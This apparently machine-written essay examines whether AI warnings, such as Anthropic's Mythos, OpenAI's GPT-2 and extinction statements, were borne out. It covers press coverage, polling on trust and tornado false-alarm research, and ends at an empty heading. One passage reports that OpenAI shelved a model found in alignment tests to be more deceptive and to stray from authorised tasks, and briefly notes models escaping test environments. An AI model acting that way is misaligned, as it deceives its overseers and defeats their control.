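A real rise in attacks can lead people to blame AI for every other failure too. Lawson (2026), who has studied decades of American predictions of "cyber-doom", criticises one example in *The Rhetoric of AI Panic*, published on 23 October. The AI critic Gary Marcus had written a post listing bank intrusions, attacks in Japan, deepfakes and a break-in at French supermarkets as signs that a predicted "perfect storm" had arrived.

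Hackers attacked the supermarkets' refrigeration systems on 11 October, and Marcus wrote that AI agents "may have" helped. Lawson found little sign that they had. Experts told Politico that the hackers had most likely used traditional methods on devices needlessly exposed to the internet, and the encyclopaedia article Marcus linked to did not mention agents. Associated Press reporters wrote that it was unclear whether AI was involved, then quoted an academic who said AI would bring more such attacks. Lawson calls this "appropriation", meaning the use of fear caused by one event to support a warning about something else.

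He also names other habits: conflation, or combining unlike threats into one that nobody can plan for; strategic ambiguity, or hinting at a cause or consequence and leaving readers to supply it; and determinism, or presenting a possible disaster as certain. In an earlier essay, *The Day After 2* (Lawson, 2026), he applied the same criticism to AI companies rehearsing for a catastrophic cyberattack that they expected within 6 to 12 months. He thought journalists were treating the rehearsal as evidence of the threat.

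Lawson is right about the supermarkets, and his criticism also applies to later stories. Newsweek reported the FBI warning alongside a run of technology outages, although officials had attributed most of them to technical faults. His complaint about determinism is less convincing, because a forecaster with good grounds ought to say what will probably happen. Marcus also deserves more credit than the essay gives him. In April he had gathered much of the criticism of Mythos that Newport used, and in October he was urging regulators to look beyond the most advanced models, a month before the NCSC reported that attackers were using cheap ones.

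### Whether the attacks bore out the warning

On present evidence, the supermarket break-in and the outages are unrelated to Anthropic's warning. The attacks that the British and Swiss agencies described are only loosely related to it. Anthropic had correctly written that AI was lowering the cost and skill needed for an attack. But it particularly feared models that find and exploit unknown vulnerabilities, and these attackers were getting in through weak passwords and old, unpatched flaws. Withholding Mythos could not have stopped them, because they did not need it.

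The autumn attacks are much better evidence for a less dramatic forecast. An earlier NCSC assessment of the period to 2027 said that AI tools would "almost certainly" help attackers exploit known vulnerabilities and would increase attacks on systems without the latest fixes. British intelligence analysts reserve that phrase for probabilities of about 95% or more. The forecast came true within the period it covered.

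The incident that most resembles what Anthropic feared involved another company's model. In October, researchers using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol found two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language most websites depend on. At least one would have let an attacker take control of the computer running a site. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *The Hackening* that a second team independently found the same problem in one night with a leading AI model. Amazon saw attackers exploiting it by 17 October, four days before the fix came out. The Internet Archive went offline briefly, and several other sites shut down or stopped accepting posts until they could install the fix.

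Nobody has established that those attackers found the flaw with AI. If they did, Anthropic's warning came true within about six months, though on a much smaller scale than "severe" implies. They could have learned of the flaw another way, because it was 14 years old, someone had noticed it in 2024 without thinking it important, and a growing number of people preparing the fix knew about it. Without evidence that the attackers used AI, the case shows that AI can now find such flaws quickly, as Anthropic had said, but not that criminals were using it to do so.

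Mowshowitz compares the episode with Y2K and credits the people who worked through the night with averting something far worse. That is plausible, since both the danger and the repair were specific. Comparing sites that installed the fix within hours with similar sites that waited would test it. The same claim about Glasswing is harder to support. Its partners removed flaws that an attacker might have used, and Mozilla alone fixed 271 in one version of Firefox. The Record reports that the NCSC's chief technology officer also told organisations in the spring to prepare for a "patch wave". But most of the autumn's attackers weren't looking for new flaws, so their failure to use the ones Glasswing closed is weak evidence that it prevented attacks. Better evidence would be a lower rate of break-ins through software the partners had scanned than through comparable software they hadn't.

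It is too soon to say that the larger warning was right but early. Attacks have become more frequent, but there is no good evidence yet that they have become much more destructive. The tools for attacks are improving quickly, however. On 1 December, a week after saying that attackers were doing nothing new, the NCSC announced "a significant step up in cyber capability", according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). Two models had solved the hardest simulated network that Britain's AI Security Institute had built, even though its designers had planted no flaw in it. The NCSC's two statements are compatible, because the first was about what criminals were using and the second was about what the best models could do. There is reason to expect that gap to close, because the resellers give criminals access to models whose developers are trying to keep them out.

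### OpenAI shelves a model

OpenAI held back a model for a different reason. Reuters reported on 28 September that the company had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks.

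In its headline, Reuters gave failed tests as the reason and made no claim about the model's power, in contrast to "too dangerous to release". The decision therefore reads like a manufacturer finding a fault before a product goes on sale. The old accusation of hype is harder to make against a company that says its product isn't good enough. By then, readers also had other reasons to take the problem seriously. Models had broken out of their test environments over the summer, and Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic less than three weeks earlier.

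OpenAI made no prediction about what GPT-6.1 Astra would do in the world, so the decision cannot turn into a false alarm as the GPT-2 announcement did. It is also harder for outsiders to judge. Researchers could rebuild GPT-2 within months and see how dangerous it was, but the case against GPT-6.1 Astra rests on tests that OpenAI designed, ran and marked. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) said that the company's stricter requirements were slowing releases. The delay was still short, because a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November.

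## How press coverage changed

When Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, it did not call the model too dangerous to release. That one headline is weak evidence that journalists have become more careful with AI warnings since 2019. Researchers have analysed tens of thousands of news articles about AI, but they mostly measured tone, subject matter and sources rather than whether journalists checked warnings before repeating them, so their results provide only indirect evidence.

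### Alarm, disappointment and alarm again

In *Conjecturing fearful futures*, Wahl-Jorgensen and Carlson (2021) studied early reporting on deepfakes, using 387 English-language stories from January 2018 to July 2019, 58% of them from American outlets. They included only stories of at least 500 words that used the term three times or more, and both read the whole sample several times to sort it by theme.

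Most of the stories described worst cases. Journalists had almost no political deepfakes to report, so they invented detailed examples, a habit the researchers call "conjectured specificity". *The Times* asked readers to imagine a fake recording of Donald Trump authorising a nuclear strike on North Korea. In October 2018 the *Daily Star* said the "point of no return for world" was two years away. Some newsrooms made their own deepfakes to show what might happen. In one by the *Mail on Sunday*, the actress Emma Thompson promoted Brexit, which she opposed.

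Wahl-Jorgensen and Carlson think journalists had something to gain, because a world full of fake video would need professionals to check it. That is plausible, but sorting stories into themes cannot establish a motive. The study also stops 16 months before the 2020 election, so it cannot show whether the press calmed down when the predicted deepfakes did not appear.

By 2021, coverage of AI in general was calmer in three leading American newspapers. For *Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026), trained coders classified 208 articles published in the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the *Wall Street Journal* from July 2021 to June 2022. Benefits dominated in 46% of the articles and drawbacks in 37%. The most common complaint, in 53%, was that AI did not work well enough. Fake news and deepfakes came up in 9%, and only a few articles mentioned a threat to humanity's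 existence.

This sobriety came from disappointment with what companies had promised, such as IBM's grand plans for its Watson system, rather than from failed warnings about GPT-2 or the 2020 election. The calm did not last. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) found that the share of articles with language evoking danger or related subjects, such as deception, weapons and crime, rose from 37.7% before ChatGPT's release to 44.8% afterwards. Some of the rise could be scepticism, since an article that mentions a danger in order to dismiss it would also count. However, the paper also reported more references to "AI risks" and "AI dangers" with no explanation of what these were, which one would not expect if reporters had become harder to alarm.

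Counts of extinction stories over time are scarce. On 8 June 2023, shortly after the one-sentence statement on extinction, a University of Nottingham blogger searched a news database and found more than 2,000 articles that mentioned both AI and "existential risk". A single total cannot show whether coverage rose or fell, but it fits the mood of that month, when *TIME* put "THE END OF HUMANITY" on its cover, according to Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*.

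The longest series comes from *Emotional Tone and Foresight in Media Discourse on Artificial Intelligence (2018–2024)* (Paluch, 2026), a University of Vienna master's thesis that used software to score the emotional tone of words in 14,752 articles from 14 American outlets. The tone became slightly more negative over the seven years, while language about the future became more hopeful. Paluch searched for the exact phrase "artificial intelligence", so the sample leaves out stories that mention only ChatGPT and may understate changes after 2022.

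Negative coverage of AI may also reflect a newspaper's negative tone in general. For *The Many Morals of AI*, Piper and Pearman (2026) used two language models to extract the moral of 8,924 articles about AI, published between January 2022 and September 2024 by 12 news organisations in North America, China, India and the Middle East. They also included 4,000 articles from the same search that were about other subjects. About 33% of the North American articles on AI were negative, compared with 13% to 15% elsewhere, but so were 41% of the North American articles on other subjects. North American articles were 15 percentage points more likely to draw a cautionary lesson about AI, and this gap shrank to five points once the researchers controlled for negative sentiment. American and Canadian journalists seem to have covered AI about as negatively as other subjects, or slightly less so.

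### The turn within 2024

The clearest short-term change came in 2024, an election year. In April a *Washington Post* headline read "AI deepfakes threaten to upend global elections. No one can stop them". By May another major outlet was running "A.I. Promised to Upend the 2024 Campaign. It Hasn't Yet." *Apocalypse later?* (Jackson and Conroy, 2024) quotes both headlines and describes concern easing as the American vote approached. Later that year MIT Technology Review's *AI's impact on elections is being overblown* judged predictions of a "tech-enabled Armageddon" to have been "blown out of proportion".

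Journalists could have found sceptics before the April headline appeared. Jackson and Conroy had surveyed and interviewed experts around the start of 2024, and many doubted that a high-profile deepfake would do much damage. Some expected national media to debunk a fake of a presidential candidate quickly, and worried more about local races with few reporters left to cover them.

Journalists wrote more about AI and the election as the headlines became more doubtful. The Abundance Institute, an American non-profit that favours light regulation of new technology, collected about 46,000 articles on the subject from January 2024 onwards. The monthly total peaked at 12,710 in September. Part of the growth is artificial, because the institute added the names of the vice-presidential candidates to its search in July. Articles also had to contain a word such as "misinformation", "deepfake" or "fake",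 so the search was less likely to include reports about harmless uses of AI.

The institute concluded that the media had responded critically, because every incident involving generative AI had prompted fact-checking. Its method made this result likely, since it found incidents by looking for similar headlines on many websites and would have missed a fake that no journalist had noticed. Its list also contains evidence that the press was credulous. The institute classed eight of the 19 incidents as not involving generative AI, and said that reports had often brought AI into them without good reason.

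Its counts for individual stories are unusable. They add up to more than 125,000, nearly three times the number of articles collected. An article can cover several incidents, but the totals were nearly identical for three different stories, an Indiana senator's advertisement (17,161), an intelligence report (17,182) and a change in foreign propaganda tactics (17,196). All three searches included the word "AI", so the filter probably counted almost any headline that contained it.

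Headlines changed, but that is little evidence that journalists learned from the earlier warnings. A reporter who wrote in April that experts were warning of deepfakes was reporting the news, and so was one who wrote in May that the deepfakes had not arrived. If journalists had learned a general lesson, they would have asked harder questions about the next warning before anyone knew how it would turn out.

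### GPT-2 and Mythos in the headlines

Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos in April 2026 was the closest parallel to the 2019 GPT-2 announcement. This comparison uses about a dozen articles, and the BBC is the only outlet that appears in both years, so it can suggest that press coverage changed but not measure by how much.

The BBC's *Researchers create ‘malicious’ writing AI* (Lee, 2019) put OpenAI's word "malicious" in quotation marks in its headline and drily remarked that a warning about convincing fake news was also an admission that the system's output was unreliable. In 2026 the BBC's *What is Claude Mythos and what risks does it pose?* quoted Ciaran Martin, the former NCSC head, as saying Anthropic's claim had "really shaken people". It also reported that many independent analysts had been unable to test the model and that some remained sceptical. A British government institute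 that had assessed Mythos could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems. The later article gave readers more outside opinion, although the BBC had not been credulous in 2019 either.

Across other outlets, the basic headline had changed little. The *Independent*'s headline had called GPT-2 "too dangerous to release, say creators". Cockburn, who wrote the article, quoted nobody outside OpenAI and did not ask whether the company might benefit from the attention. Seven years later, Global News ran almost the same headline with the names changed, *Anthropic says new Claude Mythos AI is too risky for public use* (2026). Gizmodo's 2019 headline, *Elon Musk-backed AI Company Claims It Made a Text Generator*, had used the more guarded verb "claims".

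Commercial motive featured more prominently in press coverage in 2026. Within days of the announcement, TechCrunch asked whether Anthropic was limiting the release of Mythos to protect the internet "or Anthropic?" The Irish broadcaster RTÉ asked "Could this just be hype?" and answered that a frightening model could be good publicity, but that Anthropic's caution seemed to have substance. OpenAI had faced the same suspicion in 2019, but it was easier to raise against Anthropic, which had products to sell, than against OpenAI, which the early reports on GPT-2 described as a non-profit.

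Some journalists also looked for evidence. The Star's *Is Anthropic's new AI really that scary?* (2026), a syndicated *New York Times* report, described approaching organisations that had used Mythos, only a handful of which would talk. Companies and researchers without access talked more freely, and opinions ranged from serious concern to indifference. About six weeks after the announcement, Insurance Journal published *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic's Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026). The headline was stronger than what some of the article's sources said. One person told the reporters that Mythos found more flaws than earlier models did, and from simpler instructions, which lowers the skill an attacker needs. That supports at least part of Anthropic's warning.

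Sceptical headlines can be as careless as alarmed ones, and journalists sometimes become more alarmed when they take a second look. In 2019 a writer for The Next Web mocked the "breathless" reporting on GPT-2. Six months later, after trying a larger version, the same writer published an article there titled *This AI-powered text generator is the scariest thing I've ever seen*.

Timing accounts for some of the apparent improvement. Lee and Cockburn published the day after OpenAI's announcement, while several of the more probing articles about Mythos appeared after a week or more. The first-week articles from 2026 are a fairer comparison, and they were mixed. Global News repeated the company's claim, while TechCrunch questioned the company's motives. The subjects also differed. Reporters could ask many security specialists about software flaws, but few people in February 2019 were experts on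 machine-written propaganda.

Journalists remembered GPT-2, but that did not necessarily make them doubtful. A *Scientific American* article, reposted as The Greek Courier's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model* (2026), observed that no major developer since OpenAI in 2019 had considered a system too dangerous for the public. The comparison made Anthropic's decision sound momentous, whereas a writer who considered GPT-2 a false alarm would have used it to present the decision as nothing new.

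### Criti-hype and the cycle of panics

Lee Vinsel, a historian of technology, coined the word "criti-hype" in 2021 for criticism that accepts and amplifies companies' inflated claims about how much their technology will change the world, but presents the change as bad. His examples included critics of social media who believed the companies' boasts about how well they could steer people's behaviour.

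In much of the early deepfake reporting, journalists assumed that the technology would be powerful enough to end democracy and argued only about how to stop it. Newspapers can make the same assumption without sounding thrilled or frightened. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* summarises João Magalhães and Rik Smit's study of an American, a Dutch and a Brazilian newspaper between June 2020 and September 2023. They found less hype than they had been led to expect, but all three newspapers tended to present AI's impact as unavoidable. Magalhães thinks this served the interests of big technology companies, because it left little room for people who wanted to resist the technology altogether.

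Others suspect that companies encourage the fear deliberately. AlgorithmWatch's *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* compares AI executives with the tobacco companies of the 1950s, which answered evidence of harm by calling for more research. AI executives instead talk about an enormous future harm.

Data on sources support only part of this argument. Nielsen (2024), then director of the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism, wrote in an essay on AI hype that industry sources tend to lead the coverage and that journalists often take claims about AI's abilities at face value. Vicsek and colleagues found that 71% of articles that cited only people with a stake in the product were mainly positive, compared with 12% of articles that cited nobody with a stake. Companies evidently influenced the news in 2021 and 2022, but the result was good publicity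 rather than dread. The sample ended before ChatGPT came out, and companies may have changed their approach afterward.

A commercial motive does not make a warning false. It gives journalists a good reason to request evidence, which they still need in order to judge the warning. Tobacco executives had an obvious reason to deny that cigarettes caused cancer, which justified checking their claims, but it took medical evidence to show that they were wrong. Anthropic stood to gain from making Mythos sound powerful, yet outside security firms confirmed that most of the flaws they checked were real.

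In 2020, the psychologist Amy Orben offered a different explanation, which she called the Sisyphean cycle of technology panics. A new technology spreads, and people worry about what it does to others, especially children. Politicians take up the worry and ask scientists for answers. The scientists start almost from scratch instead of building on research into the previous technology, and their results come slowly. Before they have settled anything, another technology arrives and people worry about that instead. Her examples range from novels to smartphones. In the 1940s, radio dramas caused the same kind of concern about addiction that video games caused later.

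On this account, journalists would be about as alarmed by each new technology as they were by the last, and the reporting on deepfakes in 2018 and again in early 2024 seems largely to fit. The scientific part of the cycle fits less well. Researchers who doubted that chatbots would cause mass misinformation drew heavily on earlier research on fake news and political advertising, and published their reply within a year of ChatGPT's release.

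Past panics cannot show that the next fear is baseless, because anyone who collects them will naturally pick the ones that came to nothing. About a third of the supposedly needless scares that Hansen and Tickner reviewed turned out to be real. The panic about deepfakes in elections had little basis in 2020, but deepfakes were already harming women. *Whose dystopia is it anyway?*, another study of international deepfake coverage, found that journalists reported this abuse alongside the supposed threat to everyone's sense of reality.

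### Whether reporters were just following the news

Journalists may have learned nothing and just written about whatever had recently happened. Wahl-Jorgensen and Carlson call the deepfake coverage largely event-driven. It began with pornographic videos, moved on to politics after Jordan Peele's Obama video, intensified around the congressional hearing of June 2019, and returned to pornography when the DeepNude app came out. In the three newspapers that Vicsek and colleagues examined, the number of articles about AI rose from 2016 to a peak in 2019, fell, and then rose sharply in 2023 after ChatGPT. Journalists could have produced this pattern without remembering an earlier mistake.

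Paluch's thesis is a partial exception. It compared articles from the month before each of three OpenAI releases with those from the month after, and found a reliable overall change in tone only after GPT-3, when articles became more negative. The lack of a clear change after ChatGPT suggests that announcements affect how much journalists write about AI more than how negatively they write about it. A month is also too short to capture coverage of ChatGPT, which kept growing well into the following year.

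Press alarm about AI returned soon after it had subsided in coverage of the 2024 elections. By October 2025, Kurtz (2025) was asking in *Apocalypse Now?* why the media were "suddenly freaking out about AI", citing a *New York Times* essay called "The A.I. Prompt That Could End the World" as an example. In September 2026, five months after reporters had questioned Anthropic's motives over Mythos, Philip Ball complained that no interviewer had asked Jacob Coxon or Evan Hubinger where their predictions of extinction came from.

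Changes in the news therefore explain more of the record than learning by journalists does. To test whether journalists also learned, researchers could collect every article the same outlets published in the two days after each announcement, starting with GPT-2. Coders who did not know the date could then count the outside experts, requests for evidence and questions about motive. Until someone does that, the best-supported change is that journalists corrected the forecast about the 2024 elections during the campaign. That change was narrow, because they were alarmed again when the subject changed.

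## What polls and experiments show about trust

Some people may have stopped listening to new warnings about AI because several frightening predictions had come to nothing. Polls can help test this if readers distinguish concern about AI from trust in the people who warn about it and from support for rules. Someone may fear AI, distrust the executives who warn about it and want strict rules for both reasons.

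A cry-wolf effect would show up most directly in trust, but pollsters have asked about concern far more often.

### Concern since 2021

Small changes in a question's wording can greatly change the answers, so the best evidence of change in opinion comes from surveys that repeat their wording. Pew Research Center asks Americans whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both, most recently in *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026). The polling company YouGov has asked since 2023 how concerned people are that AI will "cause the end of the human race on Earth". Gallup and Bentley University ask how far people trust businesses to use AI responsibly, most recently in *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026).

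| Share of Americans | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI (Pew Research Center) | 37% | 38% | 52% | 51% | 50% | 52% |
| Very or somewhat concerned that AI will end the human race (YouGov) | – | – | 46% in April, 43% in November | 36% | 37% in March, 43% in June | 45% |
| Trust businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly (Gallup) | – | – | 21% | Below 27% | 31% | 27% |

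Pew's figure jumped 14 points between December 2022, two weeks after ChatGPT came out, and the summer of 2023. (Pew changed the question's wording after 2021, but before the jump.) The pause letter and the extinction statement appeared in those months, but millions of people were also trying a chatbot for the first time, and the survey cannot separate their effects. In Britain, YouGov (2023) found a sudden ten-point rise in the share of people who named robots or AI among the most likely causes of human extinction, which suggests that the extinction warnings had some effect of their own.

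Since 2023 Pew's figure has stayed between 50% and 52%, and chance alone could produce changes that small. Concern about extinction has changed more in YouGov's polls. The first, in April 2023, found that 46% of 20,810 adults were concerned. By the end of 2024, the figure had dropped to 36%, according to MarketingProfs.

That drop is the best polling evidence for a cry-wolf effect. The survey ended on 3 December 2024, the same month that Kevin Roose spoke of a "crying wolf problem", so he seems to have noticed a real change. But concern then recovered, even though AI had still not ended the world. YouGov (2025) reported 43% in June 2025, and YouGov (2026) found 45% in a survey that ended on 2 April, five days before Anthropic announced Mythos. If false alarms caused the drop, their effect had worn off in about 16 months.

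Gallup's results suggest another explanation. The share of Americans who thought AI did more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026. Gallup (2025) reported that trust in businesses had risen ten points in two years, but it fell four points in 2026. Gallup did not mention extinction or anyone's warning in either question, yet the answers followed roughly the same path as YouGov's. People seem to have become more favorable toward AI in general for a couple of years and then less so, which would have lowered and then raised their fear of extinction even if they had forgotten the 2023 statements.

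YouGov also uses an opt-in panel, which anyone can join. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, leaves such polls out of his comparison because they can be badly wrong. One found that 20% of Americans under 30 called the Holocaust a myth, but Pew found 3% when it asked randomly recruited people the same question. A poll with a constant bias can still show a trend, so the ten-point drop in YouGov's series is more reliable than the 45% level. However, the later samples had only about 1,100 people each, so a change of two or three points between them is too small to be meaningful.

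Being concerned about extinction is also different from expecting it, since a person could rightly be very concerned about a 1% chance. In *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, Jain (2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters, taken about eight weeks after the Mythos announcement, that asked about likelihood rather than concern. In it, 27% said AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but only 6% of all voters named AI as one of their two most important issues.

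Of all voters, 27% thought AI was likely to wipe out humanity, but only about 2% both thought so and made AI a priority. Voters who expected extinction were therefore hardly more likely to make AI a priority than those who didn't. It would be harsh to say they don't care, since they may believe that no candidate would do anything about it. But a belief that changes so little else is probably not a firm one, and a poll that records it is weak evidence of whether people would respond to a warning.

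The national figures also don't show a political split. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned in 2023, compared with 61% and 44% by September 2026. Both groups had lived through the same false alarms, but only liberals had become more concerned, so politics evidently influenced liberals' answers more than any fatigue with warnings did.

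### The deepfake election that didn't happen

The 2024 election should be a good test of how the public reacts to a false alarm, because the forecast had a date and journalists reported that it had failed. In a Pew survey that ended in early September 2024, 57% of Americans were extremely or very concerned that people would use AI to spread false information about the campaign. In the same survey, 39% expected campaigns to use AI mostly for bad purposes, while 5% expected them to use it mostly for good ones.

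Pollsters do not seem to have asked voters after the election whether their fears had come true. The closest substitute is a YouGov question about "misleading video and audio deep fakes". In March 2025, four months after the election, 58% of Americans were very concerned about them. The figure was 63% that June and again in the spring of 2026, when it was the highest for any of the 15 harms on YouGov's list.

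People were still worried about deepfakes after the forecast failed. They may not have noticed that it failed, or they may have been thinking about fraud and fake sexual images, which the question also covers. People can remain afraid of a technology even when one of the harms they were warned about doesn't happen.

### Before and after Mythos

Most polls question a new sample each time, so a small change may only reflect a different mix of people. The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania avoided this problem by surveying largely the same people before and after Anthropic's announcement. The first survey ran from 17 February to 20 March 2026 and the second from 16 June to 19 July. Of the 1,330 people in the first, 1,241 also took part in the second.

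The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that respondents' general view of AI barely changed. The share who expected AI to affect the United States negatively over ten years fell from 42% to 39%, and the share who thought the government had done too little to regulate it rose from 65% to 68%. Chance could explain either change. The survey did detect a real shift in opposition to building data centres locally, which rose from 49% to 61%.

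Anthropic's warning therefore did not frighten the public much or produce a visible backlash. Many people may never have heard of it. The share of people who had heard "a great deal" about AI was 27% before the announcement and 23% afterwards, even though Mythos had been on front pages. But Annenberg did not ask about hacking, and people could have become more worried about that without changing their view of AI as a whole.

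Jacob Coxon's resignation in September reached far more people. The National's *'AI could kill us all'* (2026) called it the latest in "a series of increasingly dire warnings" from the industry. If repeated warnings alone made people stop listening, the effect should have been visible by then. Three weeks later, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 38% of Americans were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI "could potentially threaten human survival".

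Comparing Quinnipiac's 73% with YouGov's 45% from the spring can't show how much Coxon changed opinion, because the questions differ too much. Quinnipiac asked about something that "could potentially" threaten survival, and YouGov asked about AI actually ending the human race. Quinnipiac also telephoned randomly generated numbers, while YouGov questioned an opt-in panel online. In YouGov's poll, 18% of respondents chose "not sure".

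Quinnipiac did repeat one question in the same words. In March, 55% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives. In September, after Coxon's posts and the summer's reports of escaped models, 53% did. These results show no sign of public panic, though people may have become more afraid of a distant catastrophe without changing their minds about the AI they use every day.

In Britain, YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reported growing concern in the week of the warnings. Later American polls were also negative. In Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026), 64% held that view. In an Ipsos survey from 9 to 13 October, which Roser includes in his comparison, 17% called AI "extremely bad" for society and 2% "extremely good". The first AI-assisted attacks of the autumn had begun by then, but Ipsos finished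 its interviews six weeks before Britain's cybersecurity agency publicly reported the rise in attacks. None of these polls can show how people reacted to that report or to the FBI's warning in December.

### Worried, but not trusting

Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, wrote in September that a Politico poll showed most Americans were "buying" AI leaders' warnings that their technology could destroy humanity. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) more carefully reported that about two-thirds of respondents saw a moderate risk, in the wake of warnings from the industry. This timing does not show that the warnings caused the concern, since people had been watching films about murderous machines for decades before any chief executive gave similar warnings.

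Quinnipiac University Poll also asked Americans how much they trusted the leaders of AI companies. Only 3% had a lot of trust and 21% had some, while 29% had not so much and 45% had none at all. Since 73% of the same respondents were concerned about human survival and 74% had little or no trust in the leaders, at least 47% shared the concern the executives describe but had little or no trust in them.

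False alarms don't explain this distrust. Trust in businesses' use of AI was lower in 2023, when the extinction warnings were new, than in any later year of Gallup's survey, and it rose over the next two years as the warnings appeared to fail. Gallup's question is a poor measure of trust in warnings, because it covers all businesses that use AI, including banks and shops. But it does show that trust in those businesses was already very low when the warnings were new.

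People may also trust some sources of warnings much more than others. Coxon gave up his job to criticise his employer, so someone who suspects Anthropic of exaggerating to sell its products has no such reason to suspect him. An academic or a government agency also has less to gain than a company. A question about "leaders of AI companies" does not measure whether people believed Coxon, whose warning had just spread around the world.

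Support for rules is higher than trust or concern. In the September poll, 86% wanted companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and 9% were opposed. In the same poll, 30% would stop developing powerful systems until somebody could evaluate their safety, and 47% preferred to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise found that Americans wanted to slow AI but not stop it. When YouGov asked in the spring, 75% already wanted more regulation, so this support is not simply a reaction to Coxon.

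Some of the support for regulation probably comes from people who disbelieve the companies' warnings. Someone who thinks Anthropic is exaggerating for profit has as much reason to want an independent inspector as someone who thinks it is telling the truth. Widespread support for regulation is therefore weak evidence that people believe in the danger. It does not show much faith in governments either. When Fox News asked people whether they were confident that the government could regulate AI, 39% were in 2023 and 36% were in 2026 (Draeger, 2026, *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence*).

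Democrats and Republicans disagree more about the danger of AI. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53% of Democrats but only 29% of Republicans called its risks "very serious" in late September. In Annenberg's summer survey, 58% of Republicans still thought the government had done too little to regulate AI.

### Why steady concern settles so little

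Americans are at least as worried about AI in 2026 as they were in 2023. This doesn't rule out a cry-wolf effect, because nobody knows how worried they would have been without the false alarms.

Several things were raising concern about AI at the same time. In Pew Research Center surveys, the share of Americans who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 64% in 2024 to 71% in 2026. If fear of unemployment added eight points to general concern and failed predictions subtracted eight, Pew would report no change, even though concern would have been eight points higher without the false alarms. Concern could also rise overall and still be lower than it would have been without them.

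Concern about extinction dropped in 2024, but false alarms were not necessarily the cause. People might have been growing used to a helpful product or thinking about the presidential election. Polls of general concern can't show whether false alarms did any harm.

None of the polls described here asked people whether earlier warnings had made them less likely to believe later ones. Even a direct question would have limits, because people are bad at explaining why their opinions changed, and someone who never believed in the danger may cite GPT-2 as the reason for their doubt. A better test would show everyone the same new warning, remind a random half of an earlier one that failed, and compare how much each half believes the new one.

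### False alarms about the weather

Researchers have far more false alarms to study from tornado forecasters than from AI companies. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter tested whether American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 killed and injured more people in areas with a higher false-alarm ratio, which is the share of tornado warnings not followed by a tornado. They controlled for other differences between the storms and the places they hit.

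Simmons and Sutter found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas with a higher ratio of false alarms. An increase of one standard deviation in the ratio, a typical difference between one area and another, raised expected deaths by 12% to 29% and injuries by 14% to 32%. They also found that false alarms caused about as many casualties as longer warning times prevented. On these figures, the weather service could not save lives just by issuing warnings more freely.

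The study is the most worrying evidence for a cry-wolf effect because it measured deaths and injuries, not just what people said they would do. But the researchers could not observe anyone deciding to ignore a siren, and areas with many false alarms may also differ in ways they did not fully account for.

Surveys of people who receive warnings have produced weaker results. In *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (2015), Joseph Trainor and colleagues found that people disagreed about what counts as a false alarm and that their impressions of the local false alarm rate did not match the actual rate. People in counties with a higher actual rate were still somewhat less likely to take protective action.

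For *Cry Wolf Effect?* (2019), JungKyu Rhys Lim, Brooke Fisher Liu and Michael Egnoto ran four surveys with 4,162 residents of the south-eastern United States. About three-quarters of American tornado warnings are false alarms, but the residents thought warnings were more accurate than that. The actual false alarm rate in their county did not predict whether they took protective action. Residents who believed false alarms were common were more likely to take shelter, perhaps because people who follow the weather closely both notice false alarms and take warnings seriously.

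Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter's *Crying Wolf* (1998) is a study of people on the Carolina coast whom officials had told to evacuate for two hurricanes in the summer of 1996. The first false alarm was not an important reason for staying put the second time, even though leaving home is much more disruptive than going down to a cellar and a false alarm might therefore cause more resentment. Hurricanes give people days to decide, and people paid more attention to the approaching storm and their own circumstances.

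These findings are compatible if false alarms have a real but modest effect that surveys of intentions are too crude to detect. Simmons and Sutter could look for that effect in nearly two decades of national casualty data. Lim and colleagues relied on people's own accounts of what they do, and many who say they take shelter probably go to the window first.

The findings apply only loosely to AI. Someone in Alabama may hear several tornado warnings in a year, all from the same service and about the same danger, and can see within the hour whether each was right. Prominent AI warnings come perhaps once or twice a year, from different people, about harms as different as fake news and extinction. That is much less repetition to wear people down, but it also leaves them no track record from which to learn whom to believe. People also know to take shelter when they hear a tornado warning, whereas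 someone who believes the 2023 extinction statement has no comparable way to protect themselves, so researchers have no equivalent behaviour to measure.

The biggest difference is that the weather service doesn't sell what it warns about. When Anthropic announced that Mythos was too capable to release, it was also advertising a product, so listeners could suspect its motives before any prediction had failed. The weather studies may therefore understate how easily a technology company can lose the public's trust. They also give a reason to worry more about a reputation for false alarms than about the actual record. If people who live with tornado sirens misjudge how often the warnings are false, people who half-remember a headline about GPT-2 will probably misjudge AI warnings too.

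### What alarm does to people who hear it

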